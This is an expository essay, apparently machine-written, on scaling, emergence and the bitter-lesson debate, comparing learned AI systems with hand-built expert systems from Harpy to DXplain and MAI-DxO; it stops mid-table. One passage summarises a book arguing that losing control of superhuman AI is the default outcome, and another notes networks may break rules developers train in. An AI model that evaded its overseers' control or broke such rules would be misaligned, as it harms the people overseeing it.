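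None of these formulas predicts which tasks a model can do. The loss is an average over every kind of text, and a model could reduce it by getting slightly better at everything or much better at a few things. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8% with 13 billion parameters to 80% with 175 billion. For those sizes and 300 billion training tokens, the corrected formula gives losses of about 2.10 and 2.01. (This is a rough comparison, since the constants come from other models trained on other text.) A 4% fall in loss would not lead anyone to expect that addition would start working. This comparison doesn't show whether some other measurement would have given warning.

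### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

GPT-3 gave people a reason to think that lower loss would bring useful abilities. Before 2020, developers usually took a pretrained language model and trained it further for each task on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the examples in GPT-3's prompt instead. To get a translation, they typed English sentences with their French versions, then a new English sentence, and let the model continue the text. They typically used 10 to 100 examples and did not change the model's parameters.

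Brown and colleagues proposed that pretraining could teach a model to pick up tasks from context. Web text often contains the same small task several times in a row, such as a run of corrected spellings, and a model that works out the pattern will predict the next item better. They suspected that this ability would grow with scale, as the loss had improved. They tested the idea on eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy with several examples in the prompt rose faster with model size than accuracy with none.

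Results for the largest model, in per cent correct, varied a lot by task.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| SAT analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

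"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) reports that GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, scored 71.2% on the trivia test TriviaQA. That matched or beat models that were trained specifically for the task and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. GPT-3 also scored 65.2% on a set of SAT analogies, where college applicants averaged 57%. It did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another, and it could not reverse the letters in a word.

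GPT-3 probably wasn't just repeating answers from its training text when it added three-digit numbers. Brown and colleagues searched that text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it may have missed some, but probably not enough to explain the model's 80% accuracy. Its mistakes often included failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

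It is harder to say whether the model learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training, and Brown and colleagues left the question open. The inserted-symbols task is their best evidence for learning, because it is artificial and the model could rarely do it without examples. They also gave the model definitions of invented words to use in sentences. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed at each other". The word was new, but training text probably contains plenty of examples of newly defined words being used in sentences.

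Many researchers thought it important that GPT-3 worked in much the same way as its predecessor, GPT-2, apart from its scale. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came just from scaling up the model and its data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, recalled in a Council on Foreign Relations interview how unlikely it had seemed around 2019 that simple algorithms would improve at all kinds of cognitive tasks when given more computation and data.

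### More is different

People who expect scale to bring new abilities often cite *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), an essay about physics. Anderson accepts that everything obeys the same basic laws but denies that anyone could start from those laws and work out how large systems behave. He argues that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need their own research. Physicists did not explain superconductivity, in which a material loses all electrical resistance, until 30 years after they had every fundamental law they needed.

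Philip Anderson used molecules to show how a difference of degree can become a difference in kind. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips. The same quantum laws apply to all of them, but it makes sense to ask which way round a molecule is only for the larger ones.

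Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, applied the idea to AI in a 2022 essay, *Future ML Systems Will be Qualitatively Different*. He uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, whether gradual or sudden, which is a broader definition than an ability that smaller models lack. He gives four main examples. Cheap storage made it practical to learn from large datasets, and more computation made deep neural networks practical. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do tasks from a prompt without being trained specifically to do so. In the fourth example, "grokking", a small network trained on a mathematical task gets every training example right after 1,000 steps but only starts to succeed on new ones after about 100,000.

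Steinhardt concludes that people who forecast AI by extending past trends should expect those trends to break. He acknowledges that his list of AI examples is probably selective. The list is also weak evidence that bigger models gain new abilities, because only the GPT example shows this. Storage and computation changed which methods researchers used, and grokking came from longer training. In an appendix on other fields, he writes that parallels from sciences such as biology affected his views about as much as the AI examples did.

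Those parallels have limits. Anderson himself doubted that complexity in biology or culture arises in a way usefully similar to the simple cases in physics. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review covering physics, biology and computer science, uses the older meaning of emergence, which concerns wholes and their parts. It notes that nobody has established whether emergence requires unpredictability or sudden change. Anderson's argument therefore makes it reasonable to expect new properties in larger models, but it isn't enough to predict which ones will appear or whether they will come as a surprise.

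### Grown or built

Anderson's point about explanation has a counterpart in AI. Engineers know every arithmetic operation in a language model, yet they often can't explain why it chose a particular word. Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* contrasts this with ordinary software, where a delivery app lets people tip the driver because someone wrote that feature. He borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's description of AI systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the network's basic design, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but the mechanisms behind the model's abilities develop during training.

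Researchers can find some of these mechanisms afterwards. When an Anthropic model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal pattern for "Dallas" activated one for "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". This is a little like MYCIN's chain of rules, except that no expert supplied the steps and researchers had to discover them. In another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, they identified over 30 million such patterns, known as features. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so most remained unidentified.

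Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the same description in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and its online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrast AI with handcrafted software. Their conclusion is much darker. AI Frontiers (2025) summarises the book as arguing that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, and Lawfare quotes their prediction that if anyone builds it with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

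Amodei also considers it unacceptable to deploy very powerful systems without understanding them. But in 2025 he said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years people would have reliable methods for diagnosing a model's problems by looking inside it, though he worried that very powerful AI might arrive sooner. People who accept that models are "grown" can still disagree about how much researchers can learn about a trained model, how soon, and whether they could correct what they found.

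### The design that remains

One objection is that people design much of a language model. They choose the architecture, the number of layers, how many examples the model sees at each step, and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. These choices have large effects. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models bigger. Hoffmann and colleagues traced this advice partly to the use of the same schedule for lowering the learning rate in every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Chinchilla, a model built on the revised advice, used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and beat it on a large range of tasks with a quarter of the parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the earlier advice to the revised advice improved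 models as much as using 1.75 to 4 times the compute, with the larger gain for larger models.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks progress consists only of buying more chips. It is a weaker objection to Sutton's argument, because he wants people to design learning methods. He opposes building their conclusions about the subject into the system. A learning-rate schedule contains nothing about bacteria or French grammar, and the same schedule helps a model learn both, whereas MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides* was useful for one kind of diagnosis.

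In other cases, it is harder to separate what a system learns from what people build in. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. Convolution works because an object looks much the same wherever it appears, a fact that people knew and built into the networks. Rogers and Luccioni argued that people can also add knowledge by choosing the training text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better data changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters. How much knowledge people need to supply depends partly on how much data and computation are available for the system to learn the rest.

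## The case for combining built-in structure with learning

Supporters of the combined view accept that data is a better source than hand-written rules for much of what a system needs to know. But they argue that learning works best within a structure designed by people, and that the successes credited to learning alone already depend on such structure. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this argument in "A Better Lesson", published a week after Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019, by asking where the human work goes in a learned system.

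### Brooks on human ingenuity

Brooks's first example is convolution, which saves an image network from learning that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. He thinks learning this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Networks also lack some useful structure that people have, such as the ability to recognise a colour as the same under different lighting. One driving network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks says no human would do this, because people know stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

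Developers could try to fix the mistake by collecting more pictures of signs. Brooks replies that people would then have to assemble the pictures and use labels to encode what they want learned. He considers this just as much "building knowledge in" as writing a stage that corrects for colour, and says the same of choosing a network's architecture and designing chips to run it. In his view, people still contribute ingenuity, but to different parts of the work, and a fair comparison between methods would count all of it, along with the data and electricity.

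Brooks is right that the human work doesn't disappear, but general training methods are easier to reuse than a colour-correction stage. Human effort could therefore remain essential even if progress no longer came one domain at a time. Brooks also thought rising costs made the approach unsustainable. Companies went on to train far larger models, although he was right that few organisations could afford to.

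### Structure built into the network

A convolutional network might process a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels with a filter, which is a 3 by 3 grid of numbers. It places the filter over one corner, multiplies each of the nine numbers by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, and adds the results. It then moves the filter over by one pixel and repeats this until it has covered the image.

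Suppose the filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is 0 over an evenly lit area, and 3 where the left and middle columns are dark (brightness 0) and the right column is bright (brightness 1). The output is a map of the places where the image changes from dark to light. Later layers apply filters to such maps and can pick out corners, then larger shapes.

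Training sets the filter's nine numbers, but people decide that the filter will be small and that the same numbers will apply across the whole image. The first decision assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, and the second assumes that a pattern can occur in any position. Without those decisions, a layer that turned 10,000 pixels into a map of 10,000 values would need 100 million connection strengths, and it would have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the image.

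An assumption like this helps most when it is true and data is scarce. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in particle physics are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when people build the symmetries of the physics into the network. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, build in less structure than convolution and generally need more training images to do as well.

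### Marcus's case for symbols and world models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks that capable systems also need explicit symbols. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), he argued that language models lack proper world models, by which he means lasting, updatable representations of some set of things in the world.

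World models of this kind depend on variables, which are slots whose contents can change while the procedures that use them stay the same. An ant wandering away from its nest keeps a running record of its position, so it can walk straight home. A chess program records which piece is on each square and updates the record after every move. It checks that record to apply the rule that a queen cannot jump over another piece, so the rule works even in positions nobody has played before.

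ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a real game. Marcus argues that a model can copy openings from thousands of recorded games, but that by the middle of a game there are too many possible positions for copying to work. He also played noughts and crosses against the model Grok 3, using the letters y and z. He won in four moves, but Grok kept playing as if the game were not over.

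These were models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may not make the same mistakes. The chess errors are also weaker evidence than Marcus suggests, because a network that tracked the board imperfectly would also play openings well and make illegal moves later. Marcus calls the Othello result the only solid evidence he has seen for a learned world model of even modest complexity. Quanta Magazine reported that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting in 2025 that world models would form inside networks given enough video, 3D simulations and other data.

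Direct comparisons give Marcus better support. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes an experiment at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time and never puts a larger piece on a smaller one. The team combined a neural network that recognised the blocks with a symbolic planner that worked out the moves. This hybrid solved the three-block puzzle 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely learned model. It also solved an unseen four-block version 78% of the time, while both learned models failed, and it used nearly a hundredth of the energy.

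The puzzle suits a planner unusually well because its rules are exact and complete, and Marcus acknowledges that the team built the system for that purpose. Another hybrid needed less data than a network alone. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, used a network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they were arranged. She said that a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth as many to match it and reached 92% with a hundredth as many.

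Belle and Marcus (2026) write in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is probably necessary for progress but not sufficient. They also admit that networks may break rules that developers include in their training.

### Forbus on learning, knowledge and reasoning

In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, bases his case for integration on technologies already in wide use. He identifies three revolutions: deep learning, knowledge graphs and automated reasoning. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. People usually design its categories, and programs add many of the facts. Google's knowledge graph held 70 billion facts about more than a billion people, places and other entities. In one use of automated reasoning, Amazon engineers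 describe a new computing system in formal logic, and a program searches the possible orders of events for bugs, some of which appear only after more than 30 events.

Forbus thinks each technology can help with the others' weaknesses. Deep learning can extract facts for a knowledge graph, or estimate which line of reasoning is worth pursuing. The graph can then supply a learned system with explicit facts to reason from. But the most impressive reasoning programs needed someone to translate the problem into formal terms first, and Forbus, writing in the GPT-3 era, thought people were still better at this.

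He also saw the amount of human work required as a problem. He estimated that keeping a digital assistant such as Alexa running took hundreds to thousands of engineers. He hoped for a fourth revolution, "integrated intelligence", in which systems would maintain themselves and choose what to learn. In his version of the combined view, people build in less as the technology improves.

### A learned proposer with an exact checker

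*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns to write proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They state this goal in Lean and then write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Lean displays what remains to be proved, which is that 2m + 2n is twice some whole number. They propose m + n, Lean confirms the algebra, and the proof is complete. If they had proposed m × n, the resulting equation would usually be false, and Lean would not have accepted the proof.

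In AlphaProof, a neural network proposes proof steps. Lean tries each one and returns either an error or the goals that remain. A search program then explores further from the more promising results. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes this search as guided by a value network, which estimates how promising a position is. When such systems are trained, the reward usually depends only on whether Lean accepts the finished proof. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make successful steps more likely.

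Translating problems into Lean by hand is slow, so the AlphaProof team automated it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the training set at 80 million problems. When a problem is particularly hard, AlphaProof also trains on variants of it before trying again. Together with a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

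AlphaProof can make many bad guesses without harm because Lean rejects any invalid proof. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what the person asking meant, so it doesn't catch errors in translation. The approach also works only in subjects where a program can check answers exactly, which is much easier to arrange in mathematics than in medicine or business.

### A language model that calls tools

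Program-Aided Language (PAL) models apply a similar division of labour to everyday questions. Suppose a clinic uses 37 syringes a day and buys them in boxes of 48, and someone asks how many boxes it needs for a year. The language model writes a short Python program that multiplies 37 by 365, divides by 48 and rounds up. Python runs the program and returns 282, and the model puts the answer into a sentence.

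Python does the arithmetic exactly, but the model has to work out which arithmetic to do. If the model's code doesn't round up, Python will return the unrounded 281.35. Search tools divide the work similarly. The model writes a query, the tool returns documents or a stored fact, and the model has to judge whether the result answers the question.

This translation used to be a serious weakness. When Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3 to express a question in Cyc's formal language, the result looked convincing but implied that a date was touching a blue object. Later systems translate well enough to do difficult mathematics. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. Numina-Lean-Agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with added tools for using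 Lean. Seed-Prover 1.5, whose developers trained tool use directly into the model, solved 11.

### Symbolic AI or a learned use of tools

Marcus counts all these systems as support for symbolic AI. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues that when a model calls code, it relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work. His main example is Claude Code, whose leaked source code included a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, much of it if-then logic. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is a hybrid, not because of scaling.

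Defenders of scale can answer that Python contains no facts about clinics and that nobody gave AlphaProof a list of Olympiad tricks. People built general tools, and the model learned when and how to use them. In the 2025 *Nature* article republished by Scientific American, Sutton said that the bitter lesson still applied and that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element was "probably a mistake". Most members of a leading AI association disagreed in its survey that year, saying that neural networks alone would not match human intelligence.

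Much of this dispute is about what counts as symbolic AI. Marcus is right that these systems use symbols, but the expert-systems view also requires people to write knowledge of the subject into the system, and a Python interpreter contains very little such knowledge. Belle and Marcus themselves leave open whether adding an interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic in the same way as adding a dedicated logic solver.

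Lean's library, mathlib, is a harder case for defenders of scale. People spent many years writing its more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, notes that the November 2026 proof relied heavily on it. Mathlib is explicit expert knowledge of the kind Lenat wanted, even though a learned model determines how it is used.

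### Taking out the hand-built part

Researchers could test the two readings by removing the hand-built part of a system, measuring how much performance drops, and repeating the test with stronger models. If the drop shrank, that would suggest the models were learning what people used to supply. If it stayed large, the case for combining built-in structure with learning would look stronger. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that richer learned models will need less explicit symbolic reasoning, but that people will still need symbols to specify and check what the models do. The paper offers an argument and a thought experiment about traffic lights, but no measurements.

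Removing mathlib, or a set of rules written for one task, would be a better test of whether a model still needs human expertise than removing Python. Even a very capable model might use Python for long calculations because it takes less compute, just as mathematicians use calculators.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) comes close to such a test for Marcus's main example. METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared scaffolds, the software that gives a model instructions and carries out its actions. For each pairing of model and scaffold, it measured the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. With the model Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop of acting and reading the result in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would give. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own scaffold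 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Earlier METR tests with other models had also found no major improvement. This is good evidence that Claude Code's success doesn't come mainly from its elaborate if-then logic. But the simple loop let the model run code, so the result doesn't show that models don't need symbolic tools. METR ran the agents without human input, while people mostly use these products interactively.

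In a 2026 analysis of 18 models, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds had much larger effects. After they accounted for cost and the choice of benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. In some cases, a specialised scaffold achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Claude Code also did exceptionally well with Claude models on one benchmark. These results may differ from METR's partly because METR gave its agents large budgets and measured how long a task they could complete, while Gundlach and colleagues included cost. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some specialised scaffolds may be fitted too closely to their benchmarks, and they don't have enough data over time to tell whether scaffolds matter less as models improve.

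## What happened when both approaches met the same problem

On several tasks, one team wrote expert knowledge into a program and another team let a program learn from data. The learned systems won most of these contests. The contests are a rougher test of the two views than removing a hand-built part from a modern system, because the programs on both sides often combined learning with hand-built knowledge.

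### Speech recognition

In 1971 ARPA, the US defence research agency, began funding computer programs to understand continuous speech. It wanted a vocabulary of 1,000 words within five years, with errors of meaning in fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University built two of the systems. In Hearsay-II, separate modules held knowledge about sounds, words and grammar. Each module posted its hypotheses to a shared "blackboard", where the others could build on or reject them. Harpy combined its grammar, dictionary and pronunciation rules in advance into one network of about 15,000 states. It then searched the network for the path that best fitted the sound, dropping weak candidates along the way.

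Dennis Klatt reported in his 1977 review of the programme that Harpy understood 95% of its test sentences and Hearsay-II about 90%, while systems from two other organisations managed 44% and 24%. Sutton treats this contest as a victory for statistical methods, which is only partly right. Harpy's style of search came from an earlier statistical program, but people wrote its grammar and dictionary, so its success is better evidence for search than for learning.

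IBM's group went much further towards learning. Its system looked for the sequence of words that maximised this product:

P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce the recorded sound. The second is the probability of the words themselves, estimated from text. "The pulse is weak" and "the pulse is week" sound the same, so only the second term can distinguish them. It favors "weak" because that word follows "pulse is" far more often than "week" does, which the program can learn from text without anyone telling it what a pulse is.

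The estimates needed a lot of text, which was hard to find before the web. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. The vocabulary was five times the size of Harpy's, but the two systems were never compared on the same test, and Harpy's users had to keep to a small artificial grammar. Clearer evidence came as computers got cheaper, and by the end of the 1990s products based on the statistical approach could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer.

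### Machine translation

IBM then applied similar methods to translation. Its program Candide learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, tested it against SYSTRAN, a commercial system whose developers had spent decades writing dictionaries and grammar rules. Judges scored their French-to-English translations for fluency (how natural the English was) and adequacy (how much of the meaning survived). The Candide team published these results for 1993, on a scale from 0 to 1.

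| Translator | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| SYSTRAN (hand-written rules) | 0.540 | 0.743 |
| Candide (learned from text) | 0.580 | 0.670 |
| Human translators | 0.833 | 0.840 |

Candide's translations were in better English, but SYSTRAN's kept more of the meaning, so which system did better depended on the measure. The choice of measure mattered again in 2006, when Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues examined BLEU, an automatic score that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU ranked SYSTRAN below statistical systems that human judges had rated worse than SYSTRAN.

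Neural networks produced a more decisive result. In 2016 Google compared its new neural translator with the statistical one it was already using. Both systems learned from data, so the comparison shows progress within machine learning. Bilingual people rated the translations from 0 to 6. From English to French, the old system averaged 4.93, the neural one 5.30 and human translators 5.50. From English to Chinese, the scores were 4.04, 4.59 and 4.99. In both cases, the neural system closed about 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators. The makers of SYSTRAN adopted neural networks in the same year.

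### Image recognition in 2012

The ImageNet challenge of 2012 gave every team the same 1.2 million training photographs, which people had sorted into 1,000 categories. A program could guess five categories for each new photograph, and it made an error if none was right. AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%. The next best team had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

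The runner-up's program also learned its categories from the photographs, but researchers had designed by hand the features it first extracted from each image, such as the directions in which brightness changed within a small patch. AlexNet learned its own features. This is the cleanest comparison of the period because both sides had the same data and test, and access to the same year's hardware. However, it covers only one kind of expert knowledge, and AlexNet still had another kind built in, in the form of convolution.

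### Chess and Go

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997, fits neither view well because it relied heavily on both computation and expert knowledge, with almost no learning. Sutton counts it as a win for search, and it did examine around 200 million positions a second. But it judged those positions with an evaluation function of about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, most of which its builders created and weighted by hand. Grandmasters helped them tune the program and prepare its openings.

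AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, provided a purer test two decades later. It received only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading program with a hand-written evaluation function, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish's developers added a neural network for judging positions in 2020 and removed the hand-written function in 2023. They kept their highly engineered search, and the combination has won most of the main computer chess championships since. Chess therefore supports the combined view about as well as it supports Sutton's.

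DeepMind tested the value of human knowledge more directly in Go. The first AlphaGo learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved through self-play. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and saw no human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

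That match alone doesn't show that human games were a handicap, because DeepMind had also improved the network's design. So its researchers also trained the new network on human games for comparison. This version predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught version was beating it within a day.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge of each domain and on specialised components from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by MIRI, the institute he helped found, Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and got stronger. He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but thought the speed of the gain still counted against Hanson's view.

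AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator of Go, since the rules determine every legal move and final score, so it could play millions of games without risk. A program can't learn which drug cures meningitis this way, because it has no perfect simulator of patients and testing drugs on real ones is risky.

### XCON

XCON, the most successful commercial expert system, had no competitor that learned from data. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built it, originally under the name R1, for the Digital Equipment Corporation in the late 1970s. Digital's customers ordered computers as long lists of parts, and the lists often lacked a cable or a power supply. XCON checked each order, added what was missing and worked out where everything should go. One of its rules was, roughly, to put a certain adaptor's power supply in the same cabinet as the adaptor if the cabinet had space for it and a suitable supply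 was available.

XCON worked forwards from the facts of the order to a finished layout, whereas MYCIN had mostly worked backwards from a goal. XCON rarely had to undo a step because its rules were specific enough to determine the right choice the first time, as Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle would predict. Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of Digital estimated in 1989 that XCON and related systems saved the company more than $40 million a year.

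The difficulty with XCON was maintaining it. It had fewer than 1,000 rules when Digital began using it in 1980 and about 6,200 by 1987. Elliot Soloway and colleagues, who studied its maintenance that year, reported that about half the rules changed annually as products changed. That is about 12 rules every working day, and each change could interfere with other rules. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck therefore continued after the system was built.

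Other companies had the same cost without Digital's savings. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Several firms sold "shells", inference engines with no knowledge in them. Shells were not a viable business because most of the expense came from collecting the knowledge. Senator also notes that a working system might cover only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed well did little for a doctor's productivity, because doctors spend little of their time on diagnosis.

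### Cyc against its forecast

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum expected Cyc to need about a decade, 200 person-years and $50 million. Work was still going on when Lenat died in 2023. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the total at about 2,000 person-years (ten times the forecast) and $200 million (four times the forecast), for some 30 million assertions.

Cyc's size is harder to compare with the forecast, which was for just under a million frames, because one frame holds many assertions. At 30 assertions to a frame, Cyc would have reached roughly the planned size. If so, the project missed its goal for some reason other than a shortage of entries. Cyc did not learn mainly by reading or do its own research on anything like the scale Lenat had predicted. It did find paying uses, such as turning medical researchers' questions about patients into database queries at the Cleveland Clinic.

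Cycorp, the company that took over the project, published few results on public tests, so outsiders can't say how much common sense Cyc acquired. Language models have been scored on such tests, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big." GPT-3 got 88% right in 2020 with no examples in its prompt. Part of the test had leaked into its training text, but Brown and colleagues found that it did only slightly worse on the rest. Learning from text thus supplied a fair amount of the everyday knowledge that Lenat thought people would have to enter first.

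### DXplain against two language models

Medicine provides the best recent evidence for the older method. DXplain is a diagnostic expert system that a laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital has maintained since the 1980s. It contains more than 2,680 disease profiles, over 6,100 clinical findings, and hundreds of thousands of data points linking the diseases to the findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5.

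The researchers tested the systems on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. As far as they could establish, nobody had published the cases, so the language models could not have memorised the answers. Each system produced a ranked list of 25 possible diagnoses. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so three doctors read each case and marked the findings, and two of the researchers translated these into DXplain's terms. The language models were given the text of each case.

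The table gives the number of cases, out of 36, in which each system listed the right diagnosis. The figures for DXplain are from the version that received all the findings.

| Measure | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the 25, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| Anywhere in the 25, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
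| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |
| In the top five, without laboratory results | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |

DXplain was ahead or level in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the team came from the laboratory that built it. Doctors had also helped DXplain by picking out the findings from the case histories beforehand. The results suggest that DXplain, with forty years of curated knowledge, performed about as well as, and perhaps slightly better than, two general models from early 2024 that weren't designed for medicine.

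DXplain missed one case because its profile of a blood disorder lacked a relevant protein. It missed another, a tear in the wall of the aorta, because it counted weeks of symptoms too heavily against that diagnosis. Its developers could find both mistakes and correct them by hand, which is much harder with a language model. The systems missed different cases. Counting every version of the test, DXplain listed 27 of the 36 diagnoses, and at least one of the language models listed six of the remaining nine. The three lists combined included 33, but a doctor would have had up to 75 suggestions to consider. Feldman and colleagues suggest a more practical combination, in which a language model reads the patient's notes and enters the findings into DXplain.

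### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an early version of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system built on language models. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions or order tests, and a second language model with access to the full case reveals only what each request would have uncovered. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a third model grades it from 1 to 5 against a rubric written by physicians. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

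In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and one argues against the leading theory. The other two watch costs and check for errors. Physicians helped design this arrangement, so MAI-DxO includes expert knowledge of how to conduct a diagnosis, but it contains no hand-written profile of any disease.

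The choice of language model mattered more than the panel. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o solved 49.3% of cases and OpenAI's later model o3 solved 78.6%. Adding the panel to o3 raised accuracy to 79.9% and cut the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $2,397 a case. When cost was less of a concern, o3 with the panel reached 85.5%. The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

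The version published in *Science* in October 2026 scored 83% on the journal cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone and none was a specialist in the relevant field, whereas hospitals normally refer cases as hard as the journal ones to specialists or teams.

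It would be a mistake to set 83% beside DXplain's 72% and declare a winner, because the two studies measured different things.

| | DXplain study | MAI-DxO study |
|---|---|---|
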